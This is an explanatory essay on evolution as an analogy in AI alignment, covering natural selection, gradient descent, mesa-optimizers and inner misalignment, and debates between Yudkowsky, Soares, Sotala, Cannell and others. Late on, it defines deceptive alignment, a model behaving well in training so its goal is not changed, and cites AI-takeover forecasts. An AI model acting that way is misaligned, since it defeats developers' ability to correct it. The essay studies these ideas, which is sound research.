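# Evolution and instinct as analogies in AI alignment

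## Natural selection, instincts and the training of AI

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People in the field have drawn analogies with evolution since the early 2000s. Their best-known argument is that natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, but humans came to want many other things, so an AI may also develop goals its trainers did not intend. Some writers expect AI systems to lack the drives for survival and power that evolution gave animals, because no comparable struggle produced AI. Others would deliberately build into AI something like a parent's instinct to care for a child.

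All of these arguments apply a conclusion from biology to machine learning, but some depend on a closer analogy than others. Judging them requires a little knowledge of both subjects.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which also have long legs. Darwin compared this with animal breeding, although a breeder has an aim and chooses which animals reproduce, while nobody makes that choice in the wild.

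A single gene is enough to show the arithmetic. Take a population of organisms that each carry one copy of a gene, in one of two versions. Carriers of the favoured version leave 1% more offspring on average, so its advantage s is 0.01. If p is the share of the population that carries it, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

The numerator represents the offspring of the favoured carriers, and the denominator represents everyone's offspring. When p is 0.5, the new share is 0.505 / 1.005, or about 0.5025, so one generation of selection has raised it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

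The rise also depends on how mixed the population is. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives a change per generation proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population carrying one version. The change is largest when half the population carries each version. At a share of 1%, the same advantage adds only about 0.0001 per generation, and once every organism carries the same version, selection can no longer change the share.

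Steps this small still add up. According to the formula in ICTS's course notes, *Selection Notes 2*, a version with a 1% advantage needs about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs only about 230 more. Luck matters most at the beginning. A single new mutation with that advantage has roughly a 2% chance of surviving, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring.

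An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the protein that breaks down milk sugar, after childhood, but several human populations that kept cattle evolved to keep producing it. The variant responsible is absent from Central European samples more than 5,000 years old, and now makes up more than 70% of the gene copies in many European populations. Selection can be much faster when generations are short and the advantage is large. LibreTexts describes a macaque that was infected with a relative of HIV and treated with an antiviral drug. A resistance mutation went from undetectable to universal among the viruses in about seven weeks. Both adaptations suit particular surroundings, and the lactase variant, for example, does little for people who have no milk to drink.

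Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, both through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains that it is a sum of the effects an organism's behaviour has on its own and others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, rb > c, a trait spreads when relatedness (r) times the benefit to the other organism (b) exceeds the cost to the actor (c). Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a trait that makes an organism give up one offspring to let a sibling raise three more would spread, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. It would not spread if the sibling could raise only one more.

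Writers on AI often use "evolution's objective" as shorthand for inclusive fitness, but natural selection does not check organisms against a target. Biologists dispute how widely inclusive fitness makes sense even as a summary. Birch agrees with critics that it requires the effects of different individuals on an organism's reproduction to add up separately, which is unlikely to hold exactly in real populations. He defends it as a good approximation when selection is weak.

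### Innate drives and learning within a lifetime

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes two sources of intelligent behaviour: what a species accumulated over evolution and passes on in the genome, and what an individual learns in a single life. The second, within-lifetime learning, consists of the changes that experience makes in a brain between birth and death. It is faster than evolution. A person learns a language in a few years, with a brain whose genetic plan took nearly four billion years to evolve.

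Natural selection influences what animals learn through innate drives, which are genetically specified sources of reward or aversion, such as hunger or pain. For example, genes build a nervous system in which burns hurt, but a child learns that stoves are hot by touching one. "Instinct" is a looser, everyday word that also covers ready-made behaviour, such as a newborn's sucking or a spider's web-building. Drives matter more than ready-made behaviour for the comparison with AI because they shape what an animal comes to want in circumstances its ancestors never met.

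Evolution and learning together form a two-level optimization, in which a slow outer process selects learners and each learner then learns by a faster inner process. What an individual learns generally does not enter the genome, so children inherit the capacity to fear stoves but still have to learn the fear.

### How developers train a language model

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A large network has billions of weights, which are set through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, training algorithms adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how each weight affects the error and moves every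 weight slightly to reduce it.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, which starts at 1. The input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (2 − 3) = −4, and the minus sign means that raising w would lower the error. Developers multiply the slope by a small number, say 0.01, and subtract the result from w, which raises w from 1 to 1.04. The output becomes 2.08 and the squared error drops to about 0.85. Further steps bring w closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly 3.

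Gradient descent resembles natural selection acting on genes, because both repeat small changes in the direction that does slightly better. But selection changes the make-up of a population without changing any individual organism, while gradient descent calculates a slope and alters the one network it is training. Much of the dispute over the evolutionary analogy is about whether this difference affects the conclusion.

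Developers begin by pretraining a language model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes how they run the network over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text from books, web pages and code, and train it to predict the next one. The network gives every possible next token a probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so raising that probability from 10% to 20% cuts the error from about 2.3 to 1.6. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, as Erden (2025) notes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. Predicting well requires considerable knowledge of grammar and facts, and some sense of how people behave, but the objective measures only prediction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, calls the result "knowledge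 without behavior". Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, which teaches it to respond as an assistant.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward function scores them. A reward function is a rule that assigns reward to what a learner does or experiences. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When developers use human feedback, the scores come from people or from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, a simple check can often provide the score instead. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 used such checks because every task in their reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that errors in a learned scoring model could have overwhelmed the training signal. *What Broke & Why* likens reinforcement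 learning to a sculptor because it works on material that the earlier stages supplied. Its role has grown, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability over 2025 came increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training.

### When a learned goal differs from the training objective

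Each of these stages has a training objective, the quantity that the process measures and improves. The finished network does not necessarily pursue that quantity, or anything at all. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A designer looked for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself is not trying to do anything. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

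Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues a goal different from its training objective. Choosing a bad objective is a separate problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment. For example, a developer might reward a model for sounding confident and get a model that aims to sound confident.

A proxy is something that correlated with the objective during training and that the system pursues instead. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, and no amount of training on those mazes can favour one goal over the other. Which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to represent.

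The difference shows only under distribution shift, a change between the situations a system was trained in and those it later meets. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go straight to the wrong place. Many distribution shifts instead make a system less competent. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a program that has learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. When the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change, the program's diagnoses get worse. Comparisons with human evolution usually concern failures like the maze agent's, where the system remains fully competent but does something nobody wanted.

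### Four uses of an analogy

An argument from analogy infers that because two things are alike in some respects, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans do. How much similarity an argument needs, and of what kind, depends on its purpose, and comparisons between evolution and AI have served four purposes.

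Humans are an existence proof that an optimizing process can produce a creature whose goals differ from what the process favoured. One case is enough to refute the claim that this never happens. The argument extends to AI if evolution and AI training are both optimizing processes and no known difference between them rules out the same outcome. But a single case of this kind gives no information about how often such a mismatch in goals occurs. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an existence proof only "to some extent".

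Some people use the analogy with evolution to forecast what AI systems will do. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* summarises and rejects one such forecast, which holds that human abilities shot ahead once brains could learn faster than selection could improve them, so the abilities of AI systems will do the same. An argument like this needs a shared mechanism. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, which worked because equations of the same form govern both. The philosopher Mary Hesse put the requirement in general terms, arguing that in a good scientific analogy the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to predict, and the known differences must not include the causes that matter.

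Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed from the list that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He relied on the many shared properties rather than a known cause, and proposed an experiment to test his guess. Forecasts based on human evolution have less evidence behind them, because nature has produced human-like intelligence only once. As Hannun concedes, inductions from it have a sample size of one. A single case is little evidence of a correlation, so the forecaster has to identify what produced the result in humans and show that the same cause operates in AI training.

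Many arguments claim more than that something is possible, but less than that it will happen. Earth proves that a planet can support life. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid went somewhat further, arguing that because the other planets resemble Earth, it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing later found the argument suggestive because it concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the properties that might matter. An analogy of this strength can justify investigating a risk without supporting any particular estimate of its size.

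A writer can use evolution and the brain to explain how one optimizer might produce another. The comparison only has to hold in the respects it is meant to explain, because evidence that the mechanism occurs in AI must come from elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect their comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny, and they offer separate arguments for their claims. Such comparisons can also suggest things the writer did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues dropped an earlier term for the phenomenon, "optimization daemons", partly because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and carried human associations.

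Evolution produced brains, so an engineer might use an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies and selects candidate designs, to search for better neural networks. The idea succeeds if the design works, even if the resemblance to evolution is loose. Ratti and Zuchowski call analogies of this type generative and judge them by the research they lead to. Their model case is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, with a four-letter alphabet translated into a twenty-letter one. This led scientists to test possible codes on computers. Evolutionary algorithms have had a weaker record. Hannun, who wanted more investment in them, admitted in 2021 that they had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning systems. Scientists tend to abandon unfruitful analogies without writing them up, as Ratti and Zuchowski observe,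 which makes borrowing from nature look more reliable than it has been.

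## The argument from human evolution to misaligned AI

The argument from human evolution was first used to correct a theory of animal behaviour and was later applied to AI. Sociobiologists in the 1970s explained social behaviour as an adaptation for spreading genes, and popular accounts reduced this to the claim that people strive to spread their genes. An article in Discover calls the claim "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", because people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. A commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that few researchers had taken the claim literally, and that researchers used it instead as a simplification when modelling how animals forage or choose mates.

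In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that animals have many specialised adaptations, which respond to things that usually went along with fitness, such as food, mates, territory and kin. On this view, nothing in the brain has to track fitness itself. They wrote that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

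Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took up the phrase in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce and valuable 50,000 years ago. The taste spread because people who had it ate well and reproduced. But the taste bud itself contains no trace of the purpose of helping people reproduce. It is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes people want more of what they just ate. Where chocolate is cheap and plentiful, the sensor works as before but leads to overeating, worse health and perhaps fewer children. Yudkowsky compares it to a screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a different screw, because its purpose was in the designer's head rather than in the tool.

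A second essay from the same year, *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why natural selection did not simply produce animals that want fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such an animal is possible in principle. It would need no separate desire for food, because it would eat after reasoning that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would stop wanting sweets as soon as they became harmful. But it would need to know a great deal about what causes reproductive success. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, and biologists have only recently worked out many of the causes of reproductive success.

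The order of events also mattered, because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. The rewards therefore had to attach to things an animal could detect at once. An animal that liked the taste of fat, for example, tended to survive the winter without understanding why. When the ancestors of humans began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, which took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing its whole system of motivation. Yudkowsky summarizes the result as a single criterion that "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

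This explanation depends heavily on the limitations of natural selection. Yudkowsky contrasts natural selection with a human engineer, who would have written the goal down explicitly and so avoided the invention of condoms. Taken alone, the 2007 account gives AI developers some reason for optimism, since they are engineers. To turn it into a warning about AI, someone had to find a cause of the mismatch that also applies to AI developers.

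### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues proposed several such causes in 2019. They call the training process the base optimizer and the quantity it improves the base objective. If the algorithm the trained model has learned is also an optimizer, with its own internal search, they call the model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-optimizer's objective is called the mesa-objective.

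In this analogy, natural selection is the base optimizer. Plants are not mesa-optimizers, because they follow fixed rules that selection has already tested. Human brains are mesa-optimizers, so humans can do things without precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. The blog Astral Codex Ten retold the idea for a general audience in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. In the post, early organisms had built-in behaviours such as growing towards light, while later ones had drives such as hunger and had to work out how to satisfy them, for example by opening the fridge and eating Swiss cheese.

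Hubinger and colleagues express the relationship between the two levels in a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of weights, π is a way of behaving, and E is an average over the training situations. In the first equation, training selects the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, O_base. In the second, the model selects the behaviour that scores best on its own mesa-objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects which weights training selects only through the behaviour it produces, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

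The red doors of the previous section are one case of this. In another, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else can light it. Training rewards the model when the lamp is on. A model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, which is a clue to the intended goal. But both models earn the same score, so the clue may not make training favour the model whose goal is to light the lamp.

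This explains only why a proxy might survive training. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect training to favour proxies over the objective itself. One is that a proxy can take less computation to pursue. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realise that stubbing it slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain learns to avoid it with almost no thought, and can think about something else.

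Description length, the amount of information needed to specify a goal, works the same way. Early humans saw food and felt pain, so a drive that referred to either could have a short description. They saw nothing that revealed DNA existed, so a drive to spread it would have required the genome to specify a model of DNA as well. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ here, because natural selection has to specify a brain through the genome, which can hold only limited information.

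A model may also learn to pursue a proxy before it learns to pursue the real objective. Gradient descent adjusts each part of a network to improve the score given what the other parts currently do. To pursue the real objective, a model must learn how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the objective. Learning to affect the proxy improves the score immediately, but learning how the proxy affects the objective helps only once the model can affect the proxy.

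These arguments are informal, and Hubinger and colleagues say there is no complete theory of when a mesa-optimizer will be misaligned. But the arguments apply beyond evolution, because computation uses resources in a network as well as in a brain, and a network trained in small steps also has to acquire its abilities in some order.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses cleaning robots to illustrate two forms that proxy goals can take. One robot wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. This keeps floors clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot wants dust inside its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor because the dust is there, until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead. The human sex drive resembles the sweeping robot's goal, since people who pursued sex had children as a side effect.

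"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) made the worry a defined research problem called inner alignment. Researchers could now study when training produces mesa-optimizers and what determines their objectives, separately from whether developers chose the right objective to train for. The framework also suggested remedies, such as writing the search procedure by hand and training only the part that predicts how well each outcome scores on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues add that even then, the predictor's behaviour would be uncertain in situations unlike those in training.

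### From illustration to forecast

Hubinger and colleagues used the human case mainly to explain their terms. Yudkowsky uses it as evidence in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues that training hard on an exact objective does not create a system that pursues that objective in new surroundings, and he stresses that this happened with humans, "the only case we know about". He also claims there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect it to happen again, because the first solutions a search finds that do well on the outer objective do not have that objective as their own goal.

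Yudkowsky's fullest explanation contrasts goals with beliefs. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its error, and gradient descent corrects them. But a system with the wrong goal may act perfectly throughout training, leaving no error to correct. He also argues that an AI's abilities will generalize further than its alignment, a separate claim covered in a later section.

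He anticipates the reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He says critics who make this reply give great weight to examples in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the single example in which one did. This complaint is fair if the human example is relevant and the others are not. But with only one relevant example, the forecast still depends on the theoretical reasons, and the human example mostly shows that those reasons are not absurd.

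Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wide readership in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter uses contraception and artificial sweeteners as examples. Sweeteners illustrate the argument better than sugar does, because sugar still supplies the energy that made a sweet tooth useful, while sucralose supplies the taste with almost none of the energy. Contraception similarly allows sex without pregnancy. People designed both, which makes them closer than ordinary overeating to the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which an intelligent system uses its abilities to get the proxy without the result that the proxy used to bring.

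Across these works, the argument comes to this:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness and nothing else.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. The cause of this mismatch is general, and operates wherever a process selects minds by the results of their behaviour.
4. AI training shares that cause.
5. So trained AI systems will pursue proxies in place of their training objectives.

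The human case can show that misaligned AI is possible as long as nothing known about AI training rules out the same result. The argument doesn't require that evolution selected only for fitness, or that whatever caused the human result also operates generally.

A forecast depends on every premise in the list, and most heavily on premises 3 and 4. It also needs an estimate, which the list omits, of how far the proxies will depart from the objective and how much damage that would do. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any set of training data fits many wrong objectives and only one right one. The right one would be unlikely if training were about equally likely to produce each of them, but training may strongly favour some, so the count alone does not give a probability.

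One can also make the argument without mentioning evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical post from early 2026, argues roughly that optimizing a complicated system until it scores well does not tell you how it achieves the score, so you cannot infer much about what it will do in unfamiliar conditions without further study. Evolution then becomes one piece of evidence among others. This version is easier to defend, but it concludes only that we don't know how the system will behave, whereas Yudkowsky predicts that its behaviour will be disastrous.

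### Whether selection optimized for fitness

The first premise appears in its strictest form in *AGI Ruin*, which describes early humans as "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, disputed it in a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that selection acts on particular traits in particular circumstances. For example, birds eat the moths they can see, so dark moths spread where the background is dark and pale ones where it is pale. Fitness measures how strongly the circumstances favour one colour over the other.

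Biologists had said similar things. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. The basic theory of evolution doesn't even need the word "fitness".

Sotala concludes that AI systems should be more likely than animals to do what training selected them to do, if evolved minds kept the traits that selection consistently favoured and developers can keep their criterion constant. Natural selection sometimes reverses direction. For example, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote may do well for a while, but once their neighbours are resistant too, the toxin wastes energy and bacteria that stop making it do better. Developers, by contrast, don't train an image classifier by rewarding correct labels one week and incorrect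 ones the next. According to the post's alternative title, evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization".

A commenter under the post replied that reinforcement learning, viewed the same way, has no fixed target either. A program learning to play Go against copies of itself may earn reward early on by winning with a crude tactic. Once its opponents learn to defend against it, the tactic earns nothing. Sotala answered that the program still earns its reward for winning, so the goal has stayed the same and only the strategy has changed. The bacteria are more like a program that developers reward for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

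I think the commenter has the stronger argument here, since the two cases look different mainly because they are described at different levels. Making a toxin is a strategy for leaving descendants, just as a Go tactic is a strategy for winning. Both processes have a stable target only if we count what the strategies were good for rather than the strategies themselves. Sotala is more convincing when he says that the Go program's reward shapes its evaluation of the board directly towards winning, while humans received a mixture of drives, some closely tied to having children and others, such as the urge to make art, only distantly.

 

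Another commenter argued that animals don't pursue fitness directly because doing so takes too much thinking. Animals can evolve conditional traits, such as long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Pursuing fitness would amount to one enormous conditional trait, with the right response to every circumstance, and selection would always favour it if the thinking took no resources. It takes a lot, so animals follow simpler rules that give the same results in the places where they live. On this account, a constant criterion does not protect developers, because training also settles on whatever simple rule matches the criterion on the training data.

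So the first premise is false if it means that selection aimed at a quantity called fitness. The weaker claim that human drives spread because they led to reproduction is still true, and a proof of possibility requires only that. Sotala accepts this much, and agrees that a behaviour continues when circumstances change, whatever it was originally good for. But he rejects the further claim that a trained system's behaviour will depart unrecognisably from its objective, because people today mostly do what their ancestors did.

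His critic answered that this depends on the kind of drive. Breathing hardly changes with circumstances, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. Humans had these drives for millennia before they eradicated their first disease, smallpox, using mass-produced vaccines and international organisations that their ancestors could not have imagined. An old drive can therefore produce very new behaviour. But eradicating smallpox was admirable, so the example is better evidence that new behaviour is hard to predict than that it will be disastrous.

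### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

For the second premise, Soares relies on thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does more for your reproductive success. The offer includes an adjustment to your attractiveness that exactly offsets any risk of potential mates finding you dull. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. In another, the offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible, which would be close to the best possible offer for a fitness maximizer.

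Soares also asks whether parents would feel that they had lost almost everything of value if their children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* partly answers this by arguing that selection works on genes as units of heredity, not as stretches of DNA. If selection favored having more DNA molecules, animals could increase their fitness by packing spare copies of the genome into every cell, which would take few resources, yet they don't. If selection works on units of heredity, wanting to pass on one's traits is already close to wanting to spread one's genes, and children who moved to silicon might still carry those genes. This doesn't address Soares's other examples, which concern what people would give up for the sake of descendants of any kind.

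In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell objects that alignment should be judged by the optimizer's score rather than by motives. He takes evolution's score to be roughly the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. In a real alignment failure, he argues, a species would have become too clever to bother reproducing and died out. We might then have found signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but we have found neither. Cannell adds that some people do deliberately pursue something like fitness, citing the old nobility's concern with bloodlines.

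The absence of ruins is weak evidence. Cannell concedes that a species that had died out this way would not be around to discuss it. And as far as anyone knows, no other species on Earth ever reached the stage at which the failure could occur.

His choice of score drew the most criticism. Commenters pointed out that selection raises a gene's share of the population, which can happen while the population shrinks. Suppose each organism leaves one descendant on average, so the population is steady. Then a gene appears whose carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers. The gene also harms everyone around its carriers, and once every organism carries it, this harm cuts reproduction by 30%. The gene spreads to the whole population because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Each organism then leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 descendants, so the population shrinks by 23%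 every generation.

Cannell replied that selection also operates between groups and species, and that a gene this harmful would create pressure for defences against it. His critics answered that nearly all selection happens within a population. They also accused him of choosing the measure of success after seeing the result, which can make any search look successful. The critics are right about the biology, at least if selection means what it meant in the previous section. By that measure, people who could raise more children than they do are falling short. A commenter who put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, argued that groups with more children will replace groups with few. But that correction takes generations, and it doesn't show what people in today's low-fertility populations want.

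Still, Cannell's emphasis on outcomes has some merit. Developers care about what an AI does, and might accept odd motives that reliably led to good results. But his example doesn't show whether the results would be good by a standard the developers had fixed in advance.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, defended a related view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024), where she calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection". A commenter objected that this holds only in a very broad sense of natural selection. The commenter added that if humans are aligned with selection because they are good at continuing to exist, the lesson is that AI systems will eventually be good at continuing to exist, not that they will do what their developers tried to train them to do. Others objected that Grace had confused the survival of a group with the fitness of its members.

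*The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends the human reproductive record more carefully, arguing that a stronger desire for children might have left fewer people alive today, because curiosity and community life led to industry, and industry led to a population explosion. Natural selection could presumably have given humans a stronger sex drive but did not, which suggests a trade-off. A commenter found this impossible to test, but said the number of babies is easy to measure, and by that standard humans are "doing way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". The commenter thought that whether to call that aligned or misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

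Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether people organise their lives around fitness with whether they have done badly in terms of fitness. People do not organise their lives around fitness, and neither Cannell nor the 2026 post really denies it. The post quotes a statement of the book's side of the argument: "We care about proxies, like friendship and love and family and children." The second premise is therefore true in the sense that matters for a proof of possibility. Whether humans have done badly in terms of fitness depends on the measure and the period, and the evidence so far does not show a catastrophe.

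### How much the mismatch would matter in AI

Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans are not fitness maximizers. He also argues for a stronger claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People's love for their children looks close to caring about fitness, but a small difference between two goals can become a large one when a powerful system pushes one of them to an extreme, because the best outcome for one is rarely the best for the other.

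He considers the objection that selection never wanted anything, so humans could not have disappointed it. He agrees, but thinks this makes the situation worse, because an AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent and would have no particular reason to care about them even if they were clear. This answers the objection that evolution has no goals, but it assumes that the AI has already come to want something else, which the earlier premises must establish.

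The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book's use of evolution in a 2025 review. He objected that developers are trying to produce AI systems that behave well in unfamiliar environments, whereas natural selection was not directed at producing creatures that would maximise fitness in them. Developers can also observe a system in many different situations, including ones chosen to expose its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections about such differences in the book's online material, discussed in a later section.

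Developers' efforts help only if they change the training, as varied testing does. Adding blue doors to the maze, for example, means that training no longer rewards "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally. *AGI Ruin* points out that this method is limited because nobody can safely train a system on situations in which it really could overpower its developers, so good behaviour there has to carry over from safer situations. Human history cannot settle how well it would carry over, because that is a question about neural networks.

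*The Evolution Argument Sucks* mainly objects to relying on evolution when evidence from AI systems is available. The post draws a comparison with predicting war deaths. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war, but it would be absurd to use that figure to estimate the casualties of a war already under way when reports from it are available. The post allows that a broad comparison with evolution may have been a sensible basis for a guess in 2005, but researchers have since trained and tested a great many AI systems, and it considers even poor evidence from those better than evidence from hominids. It accepts that a selection process can produce something with goals other than the criterion of selection, but holds that evolution supports nothing much stronger. Replies to the post include a call to stop using analogies and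 a suggestion that learning within a human lifetime would be a closer comparison, while other commenters still counted evolution as one piece of evidence.

Teachers have kept using the argument from evolution. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) contains lecture notes from a course for third- and fourth-year students at Queen Mary University of London, and Hanada claims no originality for their content. The notes introduce mesa-optimizers and inner alignment, then give humanity as "a famous example". Hanada writes that evolution "optimized" humans for leaving offspring, while humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity, use contraception and gain weight on sweet food.

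Hanada uses the example to explain deceptive alignment, another term from Hubinger and colleagues. A deceptively aligned model has its own objective, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training will not change that objective. Human evolution offers no parallel for this behavior, because early humans did not know that selection was shaping their drives and could not have acted to protect them from it. In the notes, the evidence for this behavior is instead an experiment with a language model.

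## Which biological process AI training resembles

The argument from human evolution compares AI training to natural selection. Critics have proposed comparing training instead to selective breeding, in which a person decides which animals reproduce, or to the learning that a single brain does over its lifetime. Each comparison matches the main parts of AI training with different things in biology.

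| Part of AI training | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Genome | Genome | Connections between brain cells |
| Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The trait the breeder wants | Innate drives, and accurate prediction of what the senses will report |
| Data | The surroundings of many generations | The conditions in which the breeder keeps and tests the animals | One individual's experiences |
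| Designer | None | The breeder | Natural selection, which produced the genome |

The genome corresponds to the weights in two of the columns because selection and breeding change the genome. In the comparison with a single lifetime, it corresponds instead to the program developers write before training, which fixes the network's layout, learning rule and reward function. People who compare AI training with natural selection often treat the finished brain as the counterpart of the trained network. Much of the dispute starts with that pairing, because selection never adjusts a brain directly.

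### Byrnes on how people will build AGI

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason about as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Byrnes starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Evolution has the same two layers, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one. "Outer algorithm" and "inner algorithm" are broader terms than Hubinger and colleagues' "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer", because Byrnes's inner algorithm doesn't have to search for anything.

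Byrnes accepts the comparison with evolution only if AGI development meets three conditions together:

1. People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The search does most of the design work. The inner algorithm might, for example, contain its own reinforcement learning without the programmers knowing it.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can answer a question without the outer one running. People meet this condition, since nobody has to raise several generations of descendants before answering a hard question.

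Byrnes expects developers to meet two of these but not all three. They may use automated search to choose a few settings, such as the number of layers, in an algorithm that people designed and understand. Or the outer algorithm may keep running while the AI works, as learning does in a person. To hold a conversation, a person has to keep updating what they know about it, and he thinks an AGI will probably work the same way.

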